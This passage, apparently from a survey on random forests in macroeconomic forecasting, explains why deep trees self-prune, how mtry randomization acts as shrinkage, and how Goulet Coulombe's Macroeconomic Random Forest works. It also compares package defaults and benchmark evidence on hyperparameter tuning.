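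They also compare these weights with those of other methods. A linear regression forecast is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, but its weights can be negative. For example, if current conditions look like the opposite of a recession, the regression can use a past slump, with its sign reversed, as evidence for a boom. A forest's weights are never negative and always sum to one, so its forecast always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes in the training data. The example forest therefore cannot predict growth below −1 percent or above 3 percent, whatever the term spread.

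## Why overgrown trees can still predict well, and what they fit badly

The trees in a forest usually keep splitting long after there is no pattern left to find, so the forest fits its training outcomes almost perfectly. Goulet Coulombe computed training and test R-squared on 20 datasets, including six built from quarterly US macroeconomic series. With default settings, the forest fitted the training data better than the test data in all 20, often by as wide a margin as in the house-price exercise.

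| Outcome | Forest, training R² | Forest, test R² | LASSO, training R² | LASSO, test R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age of abalone | 92% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Forest fires | 81% | −11% | 0% | 0% |
| GDP growth, next quarter | 91% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 93% | 59% | 48% | 43% |
| Inflation, next quarter | 97% | 42% | 90% | 43% |

The LASSO's two figures are close together except for inflation, which probably behaved differently in the test years. The forest's two figures are not close in any row, yet it predicts about as well as the LASSO or better in every row except the fires.

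Much of a forest's training fit comes from trees reproducing outcomes they were trained on. Suppose the outcome is pure noise around a mean μ, and each tree splits until every observation in its bootstrap sample is alone. About 63.2 percent of the trees drew observation i, and they all predict y_i exactly. The rest predict the outcomes of other observations, which average roughly μ. The fitted value is then about 0.632y_i + 0.368μ, the residual is 0.368(y_i − μ), and the training R-squared is 1 − 0.368², or 86 percent, even though there is nothing to predict. A training R-squared of 90 percent is therefore very little evidence that a forest predicts well. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the noise in the deep trees does so little damage to the forecasts.

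### Greedy splitting as automatic pruning

Pruning a tree means removing its lowest splits, which are the most likely to have fitted noise. Goulet Coulombe argues that a forest prunes itself when it predicts new cases, because of the greedy way its trees grow.

Least squares estimates all its coefficients together, so adding useless predictors makes the useful coefficients less precise. A tree chooses its first split as if no others will follow and never revises it. If the tree is right to split first on the term spread, 50 bad splits further down leave that split unchanged and can only add noise within the groups that the good splits have already made.

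Goulet Coulombe shows the difference with a linear example that has 100 observations, ten useful predictors and a growing number of useless ones. Averaging 50 least-squares models, each with its own useless predictors, still leaves large errors when each model has many. Averaging 50 greedy regressions, which add one predictor at a time without changing earlier coefficients, gives errors that depend much less on the number of useless predictors.

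The next step concerns the noise itself. At some depth, a tree reaches a group of N observations in which the predictors have nothing more to contribute:

$$y_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i$$

The best forecast for a new case in this group is the group mean. A fully grown tree keeps splitting instead, until the new case shares its final group with a single past observation, and predicts that observation's outcome. Call the observation that tree b ends up with i(b). If every tree's observation is an independent random draw from the N candidates, then with many trees each candidate comes up about r = B/N times, and the forest predicts

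$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}y_{i(b)}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{N}r\,y_i=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

With 500 trees and a group of 20 quarters, each quarter supplies about 25 of the predictions, so the forest returns the mean of the 20. A tree that stopped splitting at this group would have made the same forecast. Training observations are not averaged this way, because the trees whose samples include an observation return its own outcome. Averaging therefore acts as pruning only on new data, and the forest is more accurate on its training data than on new data.

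### What perfect randomization assumes

Goulet Coulombe calls the ideal case a perfectly random forest and treats it as a theoretical device. In the variance formula for an average of trees, this case requires a correlation of 1/N between trees within the group, since two trees pick the same observation with probability 1/N.

Actual forests can fall well short of this. With only one predictor, a fully grown tree predicts the outcome of the nearest observation in its bootstrap sample, so the closest past quarter has a weight of about 0.632 in the forest, the next closest 0.233 and the third 0.086. The variance of the forecast is then about 0.46σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, however many quarters are in the group. The mean of a group of 20 quarters would have a variance of 0.05σ². Many predictors and a small mtry spread the weights out, because different trees then split the same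 group along different predictors.

Goulet Coulombe compared single trees, forests and an ideal forest that grows every tree on a fresh sample from the population, using data simulated from five known relations, one of them a tree and one linear. Each simulation had 400 training and 400 test observations, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 or 1. Goulet Coulombe made the trees deeper by lowering the minimum node size from about 218 to 2. Single trees became less accurate beyond some depth, but the forest's accuracy never fell as its trees grew deeper, and its curve ran parallel to the ideal forest's. These forests considered nine-tenths of the predictors at each split, far more than the usual third, partly so that their curves would line up with those of single trees.

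The 20 real datasets test the argument for forests only indirectly, because the comparison is between tuned versions and averages of overgrown versions of two other greedy methods, with no tuned forest. One method, boosting, adds small trees one after another to correct the errors so far. Its most heavily randomized average had a higher test R-squared than its tuned version on all six macroeconomic series. The scores were 38 against 36 percent for next-quarter GDP growth and 27 against 15 percent for inflation two quarters ahead, and only the inflation gain was statistically significant. The other method, MARS, is a regression method that joins straight segments. Its average did significantly worse than its tuned version on next-quarter GDP growth, at −12 percent against zero.

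Pruning also cannot explain all of the forest's advantage, since forests predict much better than a single tree pruned to its best depth. Goulet Coulombe conjectures that the forest prunes an underlying "true" tree that no single fitted tree can recover, because small errors in early splits carry through to later ones. The simulations could neither support nor refute that idea.

### Randomization as shrinkage

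Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, start from mtry rather than from depth. Their question is when a forest predicts better than bagging, which considers every predictor at every split. They measure a method's flexibility by its degrees of freedom,

$$\mathrm{df}(\hat f)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)$$

which captures how closely the fitted values follow the training outcomes. For a least-squares regression it equals the number of coefficients. In their simulations, with the number of final groups per tree held fixed, a smaller mtry always meant fewer degrees of freedom.

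A linear model shows how averaging over random subsets of predictors shrinks coefficients. If many regressions each use m of p uncorrelated predictors, chosen at random, each predictor appears in a share m/p of them. Its coefficient is the same whenever it appears and counts as zero otherwise, so its average is m/p times the least-squares coefficient. With 42 of 126 predictors, every coefficient shrinks to a third of its size. The result is identical to ridge regression, which penalizes large squared coefficients, with a penalty of (p − m)/m.

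Whether this shrinkage helps depends on the noise. If the true coefficient is β and its estimate has variance v, multiplying the estimate by α gives an expected squared error of (1 − α)²β² + α²v, which is smallest at α = β²/(β² + v). Noisier data raise v, so the best α is smaller, which corresponds to a smaller mtry.

Mentch and Zhou found this pattern in forests too. They compared forests that had mtry set to one-third of the predictors with bagging at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6, repeating each simulation 500 times. The forest's advantage was largest in the noisiest data and shrank as the signal strengthened, until bagging predicted better. The best mtry rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. They also added artificial noise to the outcomes of 15 real datasets, and the forest's performance relative to bagging improved as the noise grew, apart from small early dips in two of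 them.

Goulet Coulombe calls such accounts incomplete because ridge regression has similar accuracy on training and test data, while a forest does not. This objection holds for the linear theorem, which has no counterpart to the forest's gap between training and test accuracy, but it is weaker against the simulations. Bagging has the same gap for the same arithmetical reason, so an explanation of why forests beat bagging on new data does not need to cover it.

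The gap exposes a weakness in degrees of freedom as a measure. When trees are fully grown, an observation's own outcome affects its fitted value only through the trees that drew it, and those trees all return it exactly. The sum above is then about 0.632n for any mtry, even though forests with different mtry make different forecasts. Mentch and Zhou avoided this by limiting the size of their trees. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) also finds that degrees of freedom do not always track a forest's accuracy, and proposes measuring separately how much a forest smooths at training points and at new ones. That is close to Goulet Coulombe's view that the regularization acts only out of sample. His explanation and Mentch and Zhou's are reasonably compatible, since his is mostly about why growing trees deep does little harm and theirs is about how much randomness to add.

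### Deep trees in noisy data

Researchers disagree about whether to limit tree depth when data are very noisy. In the published version of his article, from October 2024, Goulet Coulombe describes letting the forest overfit as "a dominant tuning strategy", meaning one that does at least as well as the alternatives at any noise level. Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, treat depth as a form of regularization, alongside bagging and mtry. In their simulations, shallow trees do better when the signal-to-noise ratio is low, but limiting depth helps little when it is medium or high.

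*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports results that support Zhou and Mentch, although it varies mtry and not depth. In one design, the outcome is the sum of five independent normal predictors plus noise. The researchers drew 500 training sets of 100 observations and tested every fit on the same 10,000 cases. Trees kept the default node size of 5, and the forest considered one predictor at each split.

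| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.05 | 1 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared bias, bagging | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Squared bias, forest | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| Variance, bagging | 15.15 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Variance, forest | 8.44 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Irreducible error | 100.32 | 5.02 | 0.84 |
| Total squared error, bagging | 115.73 | 6.70 | 2.20 |
| Total squared error, forest | 109.47 | 6.63 | 2.34 |

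Choosing predictors at random roughly halves the variance and raises the squared bias at every noise level. In the noisiest data, the variance is much larger than the squared bias, so the forest beats bagging by 5.7 percent. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, the bias matters more and the forest does 6.3 percent worse than bagging.

In the first column, the forest of deep trees predicted worse than the training average. Always predicting that average would have given a squared error of about 106, made up of 100.3 from noise, 5.0 from missed signal and 1.1 from estimating the average. The forest's error was 109.5. It also did worse than the training average in the study's two nonlinear designs at this noise level. Perfect self-pruning would have prevented this, so five predictors evidently did not supply enough randomness. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 keeps the R-squared below 5 percent,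 which is roughly the range for forecasts of stock returns.

Economic panels have a large number of predictors, many of them irrelevant and many nearly duplicates of one another. Revelas and colleagues tested both conditions with 250 training observations, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and mtry set to one-third of the predictors. When they added 55 irrelevant predictors to the five useful ones in the linear design, bagging beat the forest by 1.9 percent. When all 60 predictors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forest won by 1.4 percent, since a split on the wrong predictor does less harm if it resembles the right one. Extreme predictor values also hurt the forest. In a nonlinear design, the forest beat bagging by 0.4 percent with uniform predictors but lost by 12.4 percent with normal ones, mostly because of bias in the tails of one predictor.

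In *Machine Learning Benchmarks and Random Forest Regression*, Segal (2004) noted that nearly all the standard test datasets of the time were hard to overfit even with a single large tree, so Breiman's good results on them were weaker evidence for deep trees than they seemed. Segal then tested forests on data that trees do overfit, 336 samples of HIV with 282 predictors. A forest with the default mtry and node size had a squared error of 608.2. Limiting each tree to five splits cut this by about 5 percent, to 575.6. A single tree with one split did as well as the best forest.

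Limiting the number of splits did not help in Segal's other example, which has 200 observations, five useful predictors and 505 useless ones. The default forest's squared error was 11.62, worse than the 10.11 of a single pruned tree. Raising mtry from 170 to 510 lowered the forest's error to 9.47. The outcome had little noise, so the default forest's problem was that its random candidate sets too often left out the useful predictors.

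Other simulations suggest that the choice of depth often matters little. In *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016), forests whose trees had at most 0.3n final groups did about as well as Breiman's default in one model and better in another. Overall, the evidence suggests that growing trees to full depth usually loses little accuracy when the signal is moderate and there are many predictors, but can make predictions noticeably worse when there is almost no signal.

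### New extremes and straight lines

Even without noise in the data, a forest cannot forecast beyond the range of outcomes it was trained on, because each forecast is a weighted average of those outcomes. A forest trained on the level of GDP would never forecast a new high, however steadily the economy grew. Forecasters avoid this by predicting growth rates, but the forest then cannot forecast growth outside the range in its training data.

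The other weakness is that trees approximate a straight line with steps. An autoregression with one lag captures simple persistence with a single coefficient on y_{t−1}. If the values of y_{t−1} are spread evenly over a range, a tree that divides the range into K equal groups misses 1/K² of the variation along the line, so ten groups miss only 1 percent. But the tree has to estimate ten means. With 150 quarters, the average variance of its estimates is 10σ²/150, against 2σ²/150 for a line with an intercept and a slope. Averaging trees with different cuts smooths the steps and reduces the extra variance, but doesn't remove it. The splits used to trace the line also leave fewer observations in each group for finding other patterns.

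Goulet Coulombe (2019, *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*) simulated series of 150 and 300 periods from an autoregression with coefficients of 0.7 and −0.2 and forecast the last 40 periods. The plain random forest forecast poorly at both lengths. An ordinary autoregression, which has the same form as the process that generated the data, was the most accurate method at every horizon.

### Trees that move the coefficients of a regression

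The remedy in the same article, the Macroeconomic Random Forest, keeps a small linear equation and lets a forest decide how its coefficients change:

$$y_t=X_t\beta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_t=\mathcal F(S_t)$$

X_t holds the few variables in the equation, such as two past values of the outcome. S_t is the large set on which the trees may split, including a time trend. Each tree searches for the predictor j and cut c that minimize

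$$\min_{\beta_1}\Big[\sum_{t:\,S_{j,t}\le c}(y_t-X_t\beta_1)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2\Big]+\min_{\beta_2}\Big[\sum_{t:\,S_{j,t}>c}(y_t-X_t\beta_2)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each group therefore gets its own regression, with a penalty λ on large coefficients, instead of the mean that an ordinary tree would use. If X_t contains only a constant and λ is zero, the method reduces to a plain forest. Each regression also includes the quarters just before and after those in its group, with smaller weights, which keeps the coefficients from changing abruptly. Each tree is grown on a sample of blocks of consecutive quarters instead of single quarters, and the forest averages the coefficients across trees.

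A split on the time trend creates a structural break in the equation, and a split on unemployment lets its coefficients differ in recessions. The linear part can capture persistence with one or two coefficients instead of a long series of splits. It also allows forecasts outside the range of past outcomes, though it can just as easily extrapolate a relation that no longer holds.

Goulet Coulombe tested several versions on FRED-QD, forecasting GDP, unemployment, inflation, a one-year interest rate and an interest-rate spread up to eight quarters ahead. The test period ran from 2003 to 2014, and the benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. A plain forest on the raw data improved only modestly on this benchmark.

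The largest gains were for unemployment. A version whose equation had two lags and two factors cut the RMSE by 25 to 30 percent relative to the autoregression at most horizons, and it forecast the steep rise of 2008 one quarter ahead. Its coefficient on a factor built largely from leading indicators, such as term spreads and housing permits, nearly doubled around recessions. Simply adding moving averages that summarize eight lags of each series to a plain forest cut its errors by about 15 percent, roughly half of the total improvement. The linear equation and the other changes to the algorithm cut them by another 10 to 15 percent.

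For inflation, the plain forest with these moving averages forecast best, with errors 12 to 15 percent below the autoregression's. Estimated persistence in inflation had fallen close to zero by the test period, so the linear part added little. The same happened with GDP at many horizons when the equation contained only lags of GDP. The gains for unemployment come from 48 quarters dominated by one deep recession, and the version with factors was the best of several for that series. A forecaster choosing a method in 2003 therefore could not have counted on the full gains.

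## Hyperparameters, software defaults and the gains from tuning

Goulet Coulombe's Macroeconomic Random Forest changes the algorithm, but most economists run Breiman's algorithm from a software package, with a handful of settings they can choose or leave at their defaults. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2019) lists the defaults that packages typically use. The table gives these defaults for numerical outcomes, where n is the number of training observations and p is the number of predictors.

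| Setting | Typical default | Effect of a higher value on each tree | Effect on the correlation between trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mtry | p/3 | Better splits | Higher |
| Sample size | n | More data | Higher |
| Node size | 5 | Less variance, more bias | Probably higher |
| Number of trees | 500 or 1,000 | None | None |

Packages also usually draw observations with replacement and choose the split that reduces the variance most.

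### What each setting does

The best mtry depends mainly on how many predictors are useful. If 60 series each carry a little information about growth, a small mtry keeps a stronger predictor such as the term spread from crowding them out, and these weaker series may help in the few quarters that the term spread predicts badly. But if only three of 400 series are useful, most small candidate sets contain none of them, and the tree has to split on noise.

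Probst and colleagues find this pattern in the studies they review. In experiments by Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau, an mtry of √p gave a lower squared error than p/3 in regression problems with few predictors, while larger values did better with many predictors. Lowering mtry reduces computing time roughly in proportion, because most of that time is spent searching for splits.

The sample size works in a similar way. A tree grown on fewer observations is less accurate, but two such trees have fewer observations in common. The effect is easy to calculate for fully grown trees with a single predictor. If each tree draws a share a of the past quarters without replacement, the closest quarter has a weight of a in the forest, the next closest a(1 − a), the third a(1 − a)², and so on. With noise of variance σ², the variance of the forecast is

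$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}a^2(1-a)^{2k}=\frac{a}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2 percent of the quarters at least once, which gives the variance of 0.46σ² found earlier for this case. Drawing 30 percent of the quarters for each tree would lower the variance to 0.18σ², but the forest would then rely on quarters that are less like the new one. If each tree's sample contains a share a of the quarters, the quarter that supplies its prediction has an average rank of 1/a in closeness to the new one, so the average rank would rise from 1.6 to 3.3.

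Probst and colleagues cite an empirical study by Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez in which most datasets did better when fewer than the standard n observations were drawn for each tree. Drawing with or without replacement made no substantial difference once the sample size was well chosen. The choice can matter when some predictors are categorical, because drawing with replacement slightly favors splits on predictors with many categories.

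Node size determines how much of the averaging happens within each tree and how much across trees. Suppose that, in the perfectly random forest, the predictors no longer help predict the outcome within a group of N past quarters. The predictions of fully grown trees then each have a variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of 1/N. A tree that stops splitting at this group predicts the mean of its bootstrap draws, which has a variance of about 2σ²/N. Half of that variance comes from the sample that all trees share and half from the draws, so the predictions of two such trees have a correlation of about 0.5.

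The variance of a large forest is the variance of a single tree times the correlation between trees, and here it equals σ²/N in both cases. With 20 quarters, stopping early divides each tree's variance by ten and multiplies the correlation by ten. Probst and colleagues write that a larger node size makes trees less correlated, the opposite of what happens here. Real splits are not perfectly random, so node size still has some effect on the forest, mostly when the data are very noisy.

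The same node size can also mean different things in different programs. In some it is the smallest group that a tree may split, and in others the smallest group that a split may create. With a node size of 5, the tree for the six quarters in the earlier example splits once under the first meaning, at a term spread of 0.25. Under the second, it cannot split because any split would leave a group smaller than five, so it predicts 1.5 percent growth whatever the spread.

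The number of trees is the one setting that users should not tune. The expected squared error of a forest falls with every added tree, so apart from chance differences, a search would pick the largest number tried. Users only need to choose a number large enough that more trees would hardly change the forecasts. According to Probst and colleagues, the first 100 trees often bring most of the improvement. They expect forests with a low mtry or a small sample for each tree to need more, because the trees in such forests differ more from one another.

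When a forest predicts categories, its error rate can rise with the number of trees. Suppose each tree independently has a 45 percent chance of correctly classifying a particular quarter as a recession. A single tree is wrong 55 percent of the time, but the majority vote of 101 trees is wrong about 84 percent of the time. The increase reflects a crude measure of accuracy more than a fault in large forests, and it disappears if the forecaster scores the predicted probability with squared error.

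The standard split rule is biased toward predictors with many possible cuts. An interest rate with 200 distinct values has 199 possible cuts, while a yes-or-no indicator for an oil embargo has one. If neither is useful, the interest rate has many more chances to look useful by accident. Conditional inference forests reduce this bias by first choosing the predictor with a statistical test and then looking for the cut. Extremely randomized trees draw the cuts at random, which makes the trees faster to build and adds another source of variation among them. Probst and colleagues found no split rule that predicts best in general.

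### One name, several models

Packages differ in their default mtry, the most important of these settings. Borup, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting predictors in random forest regression*, list the defaults that four common programs use for numerical outcomes. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to the 126 series of FRED-MD and to a set of 464 predictors. Beck and Wolf (2026), in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, built the second set from 111 of the FRED-MD series, four principal components and past inflation, with four lags of each.

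| Package | Language | Default mtry | With 126 predictors | With 464 predictors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ranger | R | √p | 11 | 21 |
| randomForest | R | p/3 | 42 | 154 |
| TreeBagger | MATLAB | p/3 | 42 | 154 |
| scikit-learn | Python | p | 126 | 464 |

(A third of 464 is 154.7. The table rounds down, as Beck and Wolf do, while Borup and colleagues describe rounding up.)

The scikit-learn default considers every predictor at every split, so it is plain bagging under the name of a random forest. The ranger default considers fewer than one predictor in twenty. Suppose that only five of the 464 predictors are useful. The chance that a random set of m candidates includes at least one of them is

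$$1-\binom{459}{m}\Big/\binom{464}{m}$$

The chance that a split has at least one useful predictor among its candidates is 21 percent for the ranger default, 87 percent for the one-third rule and 100 percent for scikit-learn. Trees grown by ranger would therefore have to split on a useless predictor nearly four times out of five. When a useful predictor is a candidate, however, it would be compared with only 20 other candidates in ranger, against 463 in scikit-learn.

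Beck and Wolf ran their forests in ranger but replaced its default mtry with a third of the predictors, in line with Breiman's finding that regression needs higher values than classification. They kept ranger's other defaults and did no tuning, because an earlier inflation study by Medeiros and co-authors had found similar results across a range of settings. Borup and colleagues used scikit-learn and also changed its default to a third. Economists who say they used a standard forest may therefore mean the convention in their field, which can differ from their software's default.

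### What tuning adds in classification

The best-known measurements of the gains from tuning come from classification, where the forest predicts a category. In 2018, Probst, Bischl and Boulesteix compared tuned forests with forests at package defaults on 38 datasets. They reported the results as the area under the curve (AUC). With two categories, such as firms that go bankrupt and firms that do not, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bankrupt firm a higher risk than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

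| Setting tuned | Average gain in AUC |
| --- | --- |
| mtry | 0.006 |
| Sample size | 0.004 |
| Replacement | 0.002 |
| Node size | 0.001 |
| Tuned together | 0.010 |

Tuning the settings together lets the forest rank about one more pair in a hundred correctly. The gains from tuning each setting separately add up to 0.013, more than the joint gain, so the settings partly substitute for one another. This makes sense for mtry and sample size, which both make trees less alike. On some datasets the joint gain was about 0.03. Other methods, such as support vector machines, gain far more from tuning than forests do.

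Probst and colleagues then ran their own benchmark on 39 binary classification datasets with no missing values. Their tuning package, tuneRanger, first tries 30 random combinations of mtry, sample size and node size and records the OOB error of each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the error from the settings, uses the model to pick a promising new combination, and updates the model with the result. After 70 such steps, it averages the settings of the best 5 percent of combinations. Among the other tuners, mlrHyperopt uses the same kind of search and the rest are simpler. For instance, caret tries only three values of mtry, and tuneRF keeps halving or doubling mtry as long as the OOB error falls enough.

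| Method | Error rate | AUC | Training time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ranger defaults | 10.54% | 0.9128 | 4 |
| caret | 9.72% | 0.9190 | 1,216 |
| tuneRF | 9.42% | 0.9174 | 863 |
| mlrHyperopt | 9.34% | 0.9197 | 2,713 |
| tuneRanger | 9.23% | 0.9191 | 904 |

The best tuner cut the share of misclassified cases by 1.3 percentage points, or about an eighth, and took 234 times as long. These figures are averages over 39 datasets, and two of the datasets account for more than half of the gain in accuracy. On those two, the default forest's error rate was about 15 points higher than that of the tuned forests, which adds about 0.8 points to the average gain. On the other 37, tuning lowered the error rate by an average of slightly under 0.6 points.

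Most of the benefit came from tuning mtry. When Probst and colleagues tuned only mtry, the error rate was about 0.4 points higher than when they tuned all three settings.

These results apply most directly to rare-event problems in economics, such as predicting loan defaults or recessions, and less to forecasts of inflation or output. Many packages use different default values of mtry for classification and regression. A small change in a predicted probability changes the error rate only if the probability crosses the cutoff between categories, whereas any change in a numerical forecast affects the RMSE. The datasets also have no time order, so the OOB error is a sound guide to the best settings, but it is much less reliable for macroeconomic series.

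### Two datasets on which the defaults failed

One of the two bad cases is monks-problems-2, an artificial dataset with six categorical predictors. The outcome is 1 if exactly two of the six take a particular value and 0 otherwise, so a tree must split on the right predictor at each point to determine how many have that value. The default mtry is √6, rounded down to 2, so each split must use one of two randomly chosen predictors, even if neither is informative at that point. With mtry at 6, the forest predicts almost perfectly.

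The other, madelon, has 20 informative predictors and 480 uninformative ones. The default mtry is 22, so a candidate set contains 0.88 informative predictors on average, and about 40 percent of the sets contain none. Tuning raised mtry and improved performance considerably. If the default had been a third of the predictors, as it is in randomForest for numerical outcomes, nearly every candidate set would have included an informative one.

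Economic data are more likely to resemble madelon than monks-problems-2, because a forecaster who adds lags of every series in a large panel creates hundreds of predictors, many of which may be unrelated to the outcome. Segal's example also had 505 useless predictors, and a forest did worse on it than a single pruned tree. The outcome was numerical and mtry was one-third of the predictors, so switching from √p to p/3 does not always solve the problem.

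### Too many useless predictors

Borup and colleagues work out why a higher mtry may not be enough. A tree splits on a useful predictor only if that predictor is among the candidates and also reduces the variance by more than every useless candidate does. They prove bounds on the probability ρ of splitting on a useful predictor:

$$P(2\delta_n<C^*)\;\le\;\rho\;\le\;P(\text{at least one useful predictor is a candidate})$$

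C* is the largest drop in variance that a useful candidate would bring in an unlimited sample. δ_n is the largest gap, over all predictors and cuts, between the drop measured in the actual sample and the true drop. If δ_n is at most C*/2, no useless predictor can beat the best useful one, which gives the lower bound.

Raising mtry increases the upper bound on the probability that a split uses a useful predictor. With 40 predictors, five of them useful, and an mtry of 14, the bound is 90 percent. The actual probability can be far lower in a small sample, because a higher mtry also lets in more useless candidates, each of which may look good by chance. The probability approaches the bound only as the sample grows.

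Borup and colleagues simulated how often a tree's first split uses the only useful predictor when mtry equals p, so that the tree considers every predictor. Financial forecasters might have 100 observations and be able to predict at most a tenth of the outcome's variance. In that setting, if about 5 percent of the predictors are useful, the simulations suggest that the tree splits on a useful one only about half of the time.

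The shape of the relation also affects whether a tree finds the useful predictor. When the outcome rose and fell repeatedly with that predictor, as in a seasonal pattern, a single cut achieved little because high and low values fell on both sides of it. With eight such cycles and eight predictors, the tree chose the useful one less than 20 percent of the time at every sample size and noise level tested, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice.

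Their remedy, which they call targeting, is to remove weak predictors before growing the forest. They fit a LASSO to the outcome, keep the predictors with nonzero coefficients, and grow the forest on those alone. This makes each tree more accurate as long as the LASSO keeps all the useful predictors. It also makes the trees more alike, so keeping too few predictors raises the forest's error. A LASSO fits linear relations, so it can discard a predictor whose effect is strongly nonlinear, the kind of effect a forest is supposed to find.

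Borup and colleagues tested the method on monthly FRED-MD data from 1970 to 2018, with 100 predictors and forecasts from 1985 onward. They also used 14 predictors to forecast the US equity premium, the return on stocks in excess of a safe interest rate. In both cases the ordinary and targeted forests had the same settings, with mtry at one-third and at most three levels of splits. The table shows the targeted forest's mean squared error divided by the ordinary forest's, when the LASSO keeps 20 of the 100 macroeconomic predictors or five of the 14 financial ones.

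| Outcome | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment growth | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.920 |
| Industrial production growth | 1.021 | 1.001 | 0.875 |
| Change in consumer price inflation | 1.006 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| Equity premium | 0.979 | 1.015 | 0.941 |

Targeting made little difference one month ahead and helped most at a year, except for inflation. The largest gain in the table is a 12.5 percent reduction in mean squared error for industrial production, or about 6.5 percent in RMSE. That gain and the 8.0 percent gain for employment are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 8.5 percent gain for inflation at three months is not significant even at the 10 percent level.

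The number of predictors to keep is also a hyperparameter. In these data, keeping 10 predictors instead of 20 improved forecasts of employment a year ahead but worsened those of industrial production, and a forecaster could not have known this in advance. In the published version of the article, Borup, Christensen and colleagues (2023) recommend keeping the best 5 to 30 percent of predictors and report improvements of up to 21 percent over an ordinary forest.

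### Whether one setting can stay at its default

The benchmark averages do not show how often a user would lose much by not tuning. Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tried to answer this for one setting at a time. On 59 classification datasets, they compared tuning all of a forest's settings with fixing one and tuning the rest. Each tuning run tried 100 random combinations and chose the best by cross-validation within the training data. They then measured the error on data not used in the choice, and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

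They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the usual starting assumption. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that two methods are equally good, so a small experiment can easily fail to find a difference. Here it is that the fixed default setting is worse by at least some margin, in this case a 1 percent rise in the median error rate, for example from 10 to 10.1 percent. The researcher can call the default good enough only if there is strong evidence that the loss is smaller than this.

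The forest passed this test for every setting except one version of mtry. Scikit-learn's default for classification, √p, passed, but p^0.74, a formula that Weerts and colleagues had fitted to the best settings on the same collection of datasets, did not. For most other settings, they tested values they had derived from the other datasets in the collection, such as growing every tree on all the training observations instead of a bootstrap sample, so those results do not directly confirm scikit-learn's defaults.

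Fixing mtry at √p raised the error rate by 3.1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 percent, because the loss was large on a few datasets. This fits the evidence from monks-problems-2 and madelon. Leaving mtry at this default is harmless on a typical dataset but occasionally raises the error rate a lot, and a test of the median cannot detect those cases. Weerts and colleagues also left out 14 datasets, 13 because they took too long to run and one because its many categorical predictors caused technical problems. All 14 had relatively many predictors, observations or both, so the results may omit some of the most likely failures.

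Fixing a setting sometimes worked better than tuning it. Setting the minimum number of observations in each final group to 1, which amounts to no restriction, gave an error rate about 5 percent lower than tuning this minimum did. A full search would have found the value 1 if it was best, but the random search chose among the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Only about five of its 100 trials therefore used a minimum of 1, and those trials also needed good values for the other settings. A search with few trials can do better if it concentrates on mtry and leaves the less important settings fixed.

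### Evidence from regression problems

Studies of default forests for numerical outcomes are scarcer. *How to Out-Perform Default Random Forest Regression* (Bilolikar, More and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on 151 datasets about rivers and water flows. The datasets had 94 to 1,366 observations and 3 to 100 predictors, so they were closer in size to economic panels than most machine-learning benchmarks are. Three of the methods were forests: one with ranger's defaults, one with better defaults that Probst and co-authors derived from classification data, and one with settings chosen by a model trained to predict good settings from a dataset's characteristics. The other three were versions of XGBoost, a popular form of boosting, with settings chosen in the same three ways.

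The default forest's ranking among the six methods depended on the accuracy measure. On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the hydrologists' name for a measure with the same formula as the out-of-sample R-squared, it was the worst on 25 datasets and the best on 11. The forests with other settings usually beat it on this measure, mostly by small margins, though a few gains exceeded 0.1. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the default forest was the worst on 117 datasets and the best on none.

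The Kling–Gupta measure combines the correlation between predictions and outcomes with penalties for predictions that are too high or too low on average, or that vary too much or too little. A forest with a small mtry shrinks its predictions toward the mean, so it probably gets a lower score for varying too little, even when the shrinkage lowers its squared error. The first measure is more relevant to economists who judge forecasts by RMSE, and the default forest did tolerably well on it.

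High values of mtry worked well on these data. Bilolikar and colleagues recommend 65 percent of the predictors for the first measure and 88.5 percent for the second, compared with 25.7 percent in the defaults derived by Probst and co-authors. With 464 predictors, these percentages correspond to about 302, 411 and 119 predictors, while ranger would use 21. The recommendations are quite noisy, however. The same procedure produced a recommendation of 49 trees for the first measure, although a forest of 49 trees cannot have a lower expected squared error than a larger one with the same settings. The 151 datasets also come from only eight sources, each supplying several outcomes with much the same predictors, so they amount to far fewer than 151 independent tests.

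### Defaults as a starting point

Someone who does decide to tune could still save time by starting the search near the defaults. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, tested this idea for the kind of search that tuneRanger uses, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next settings to try. They ran Bayesian optimization with three software libraries to tune forests, support vector machines and neural networks on five datasets, two of which had numerical outcomes. They started some searches at or near the defaults and others at random points.

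They counted a win for a start when it led to a final score at least 0.3 percent better or reached its best score at least 10 percent faster, and they left out ties.

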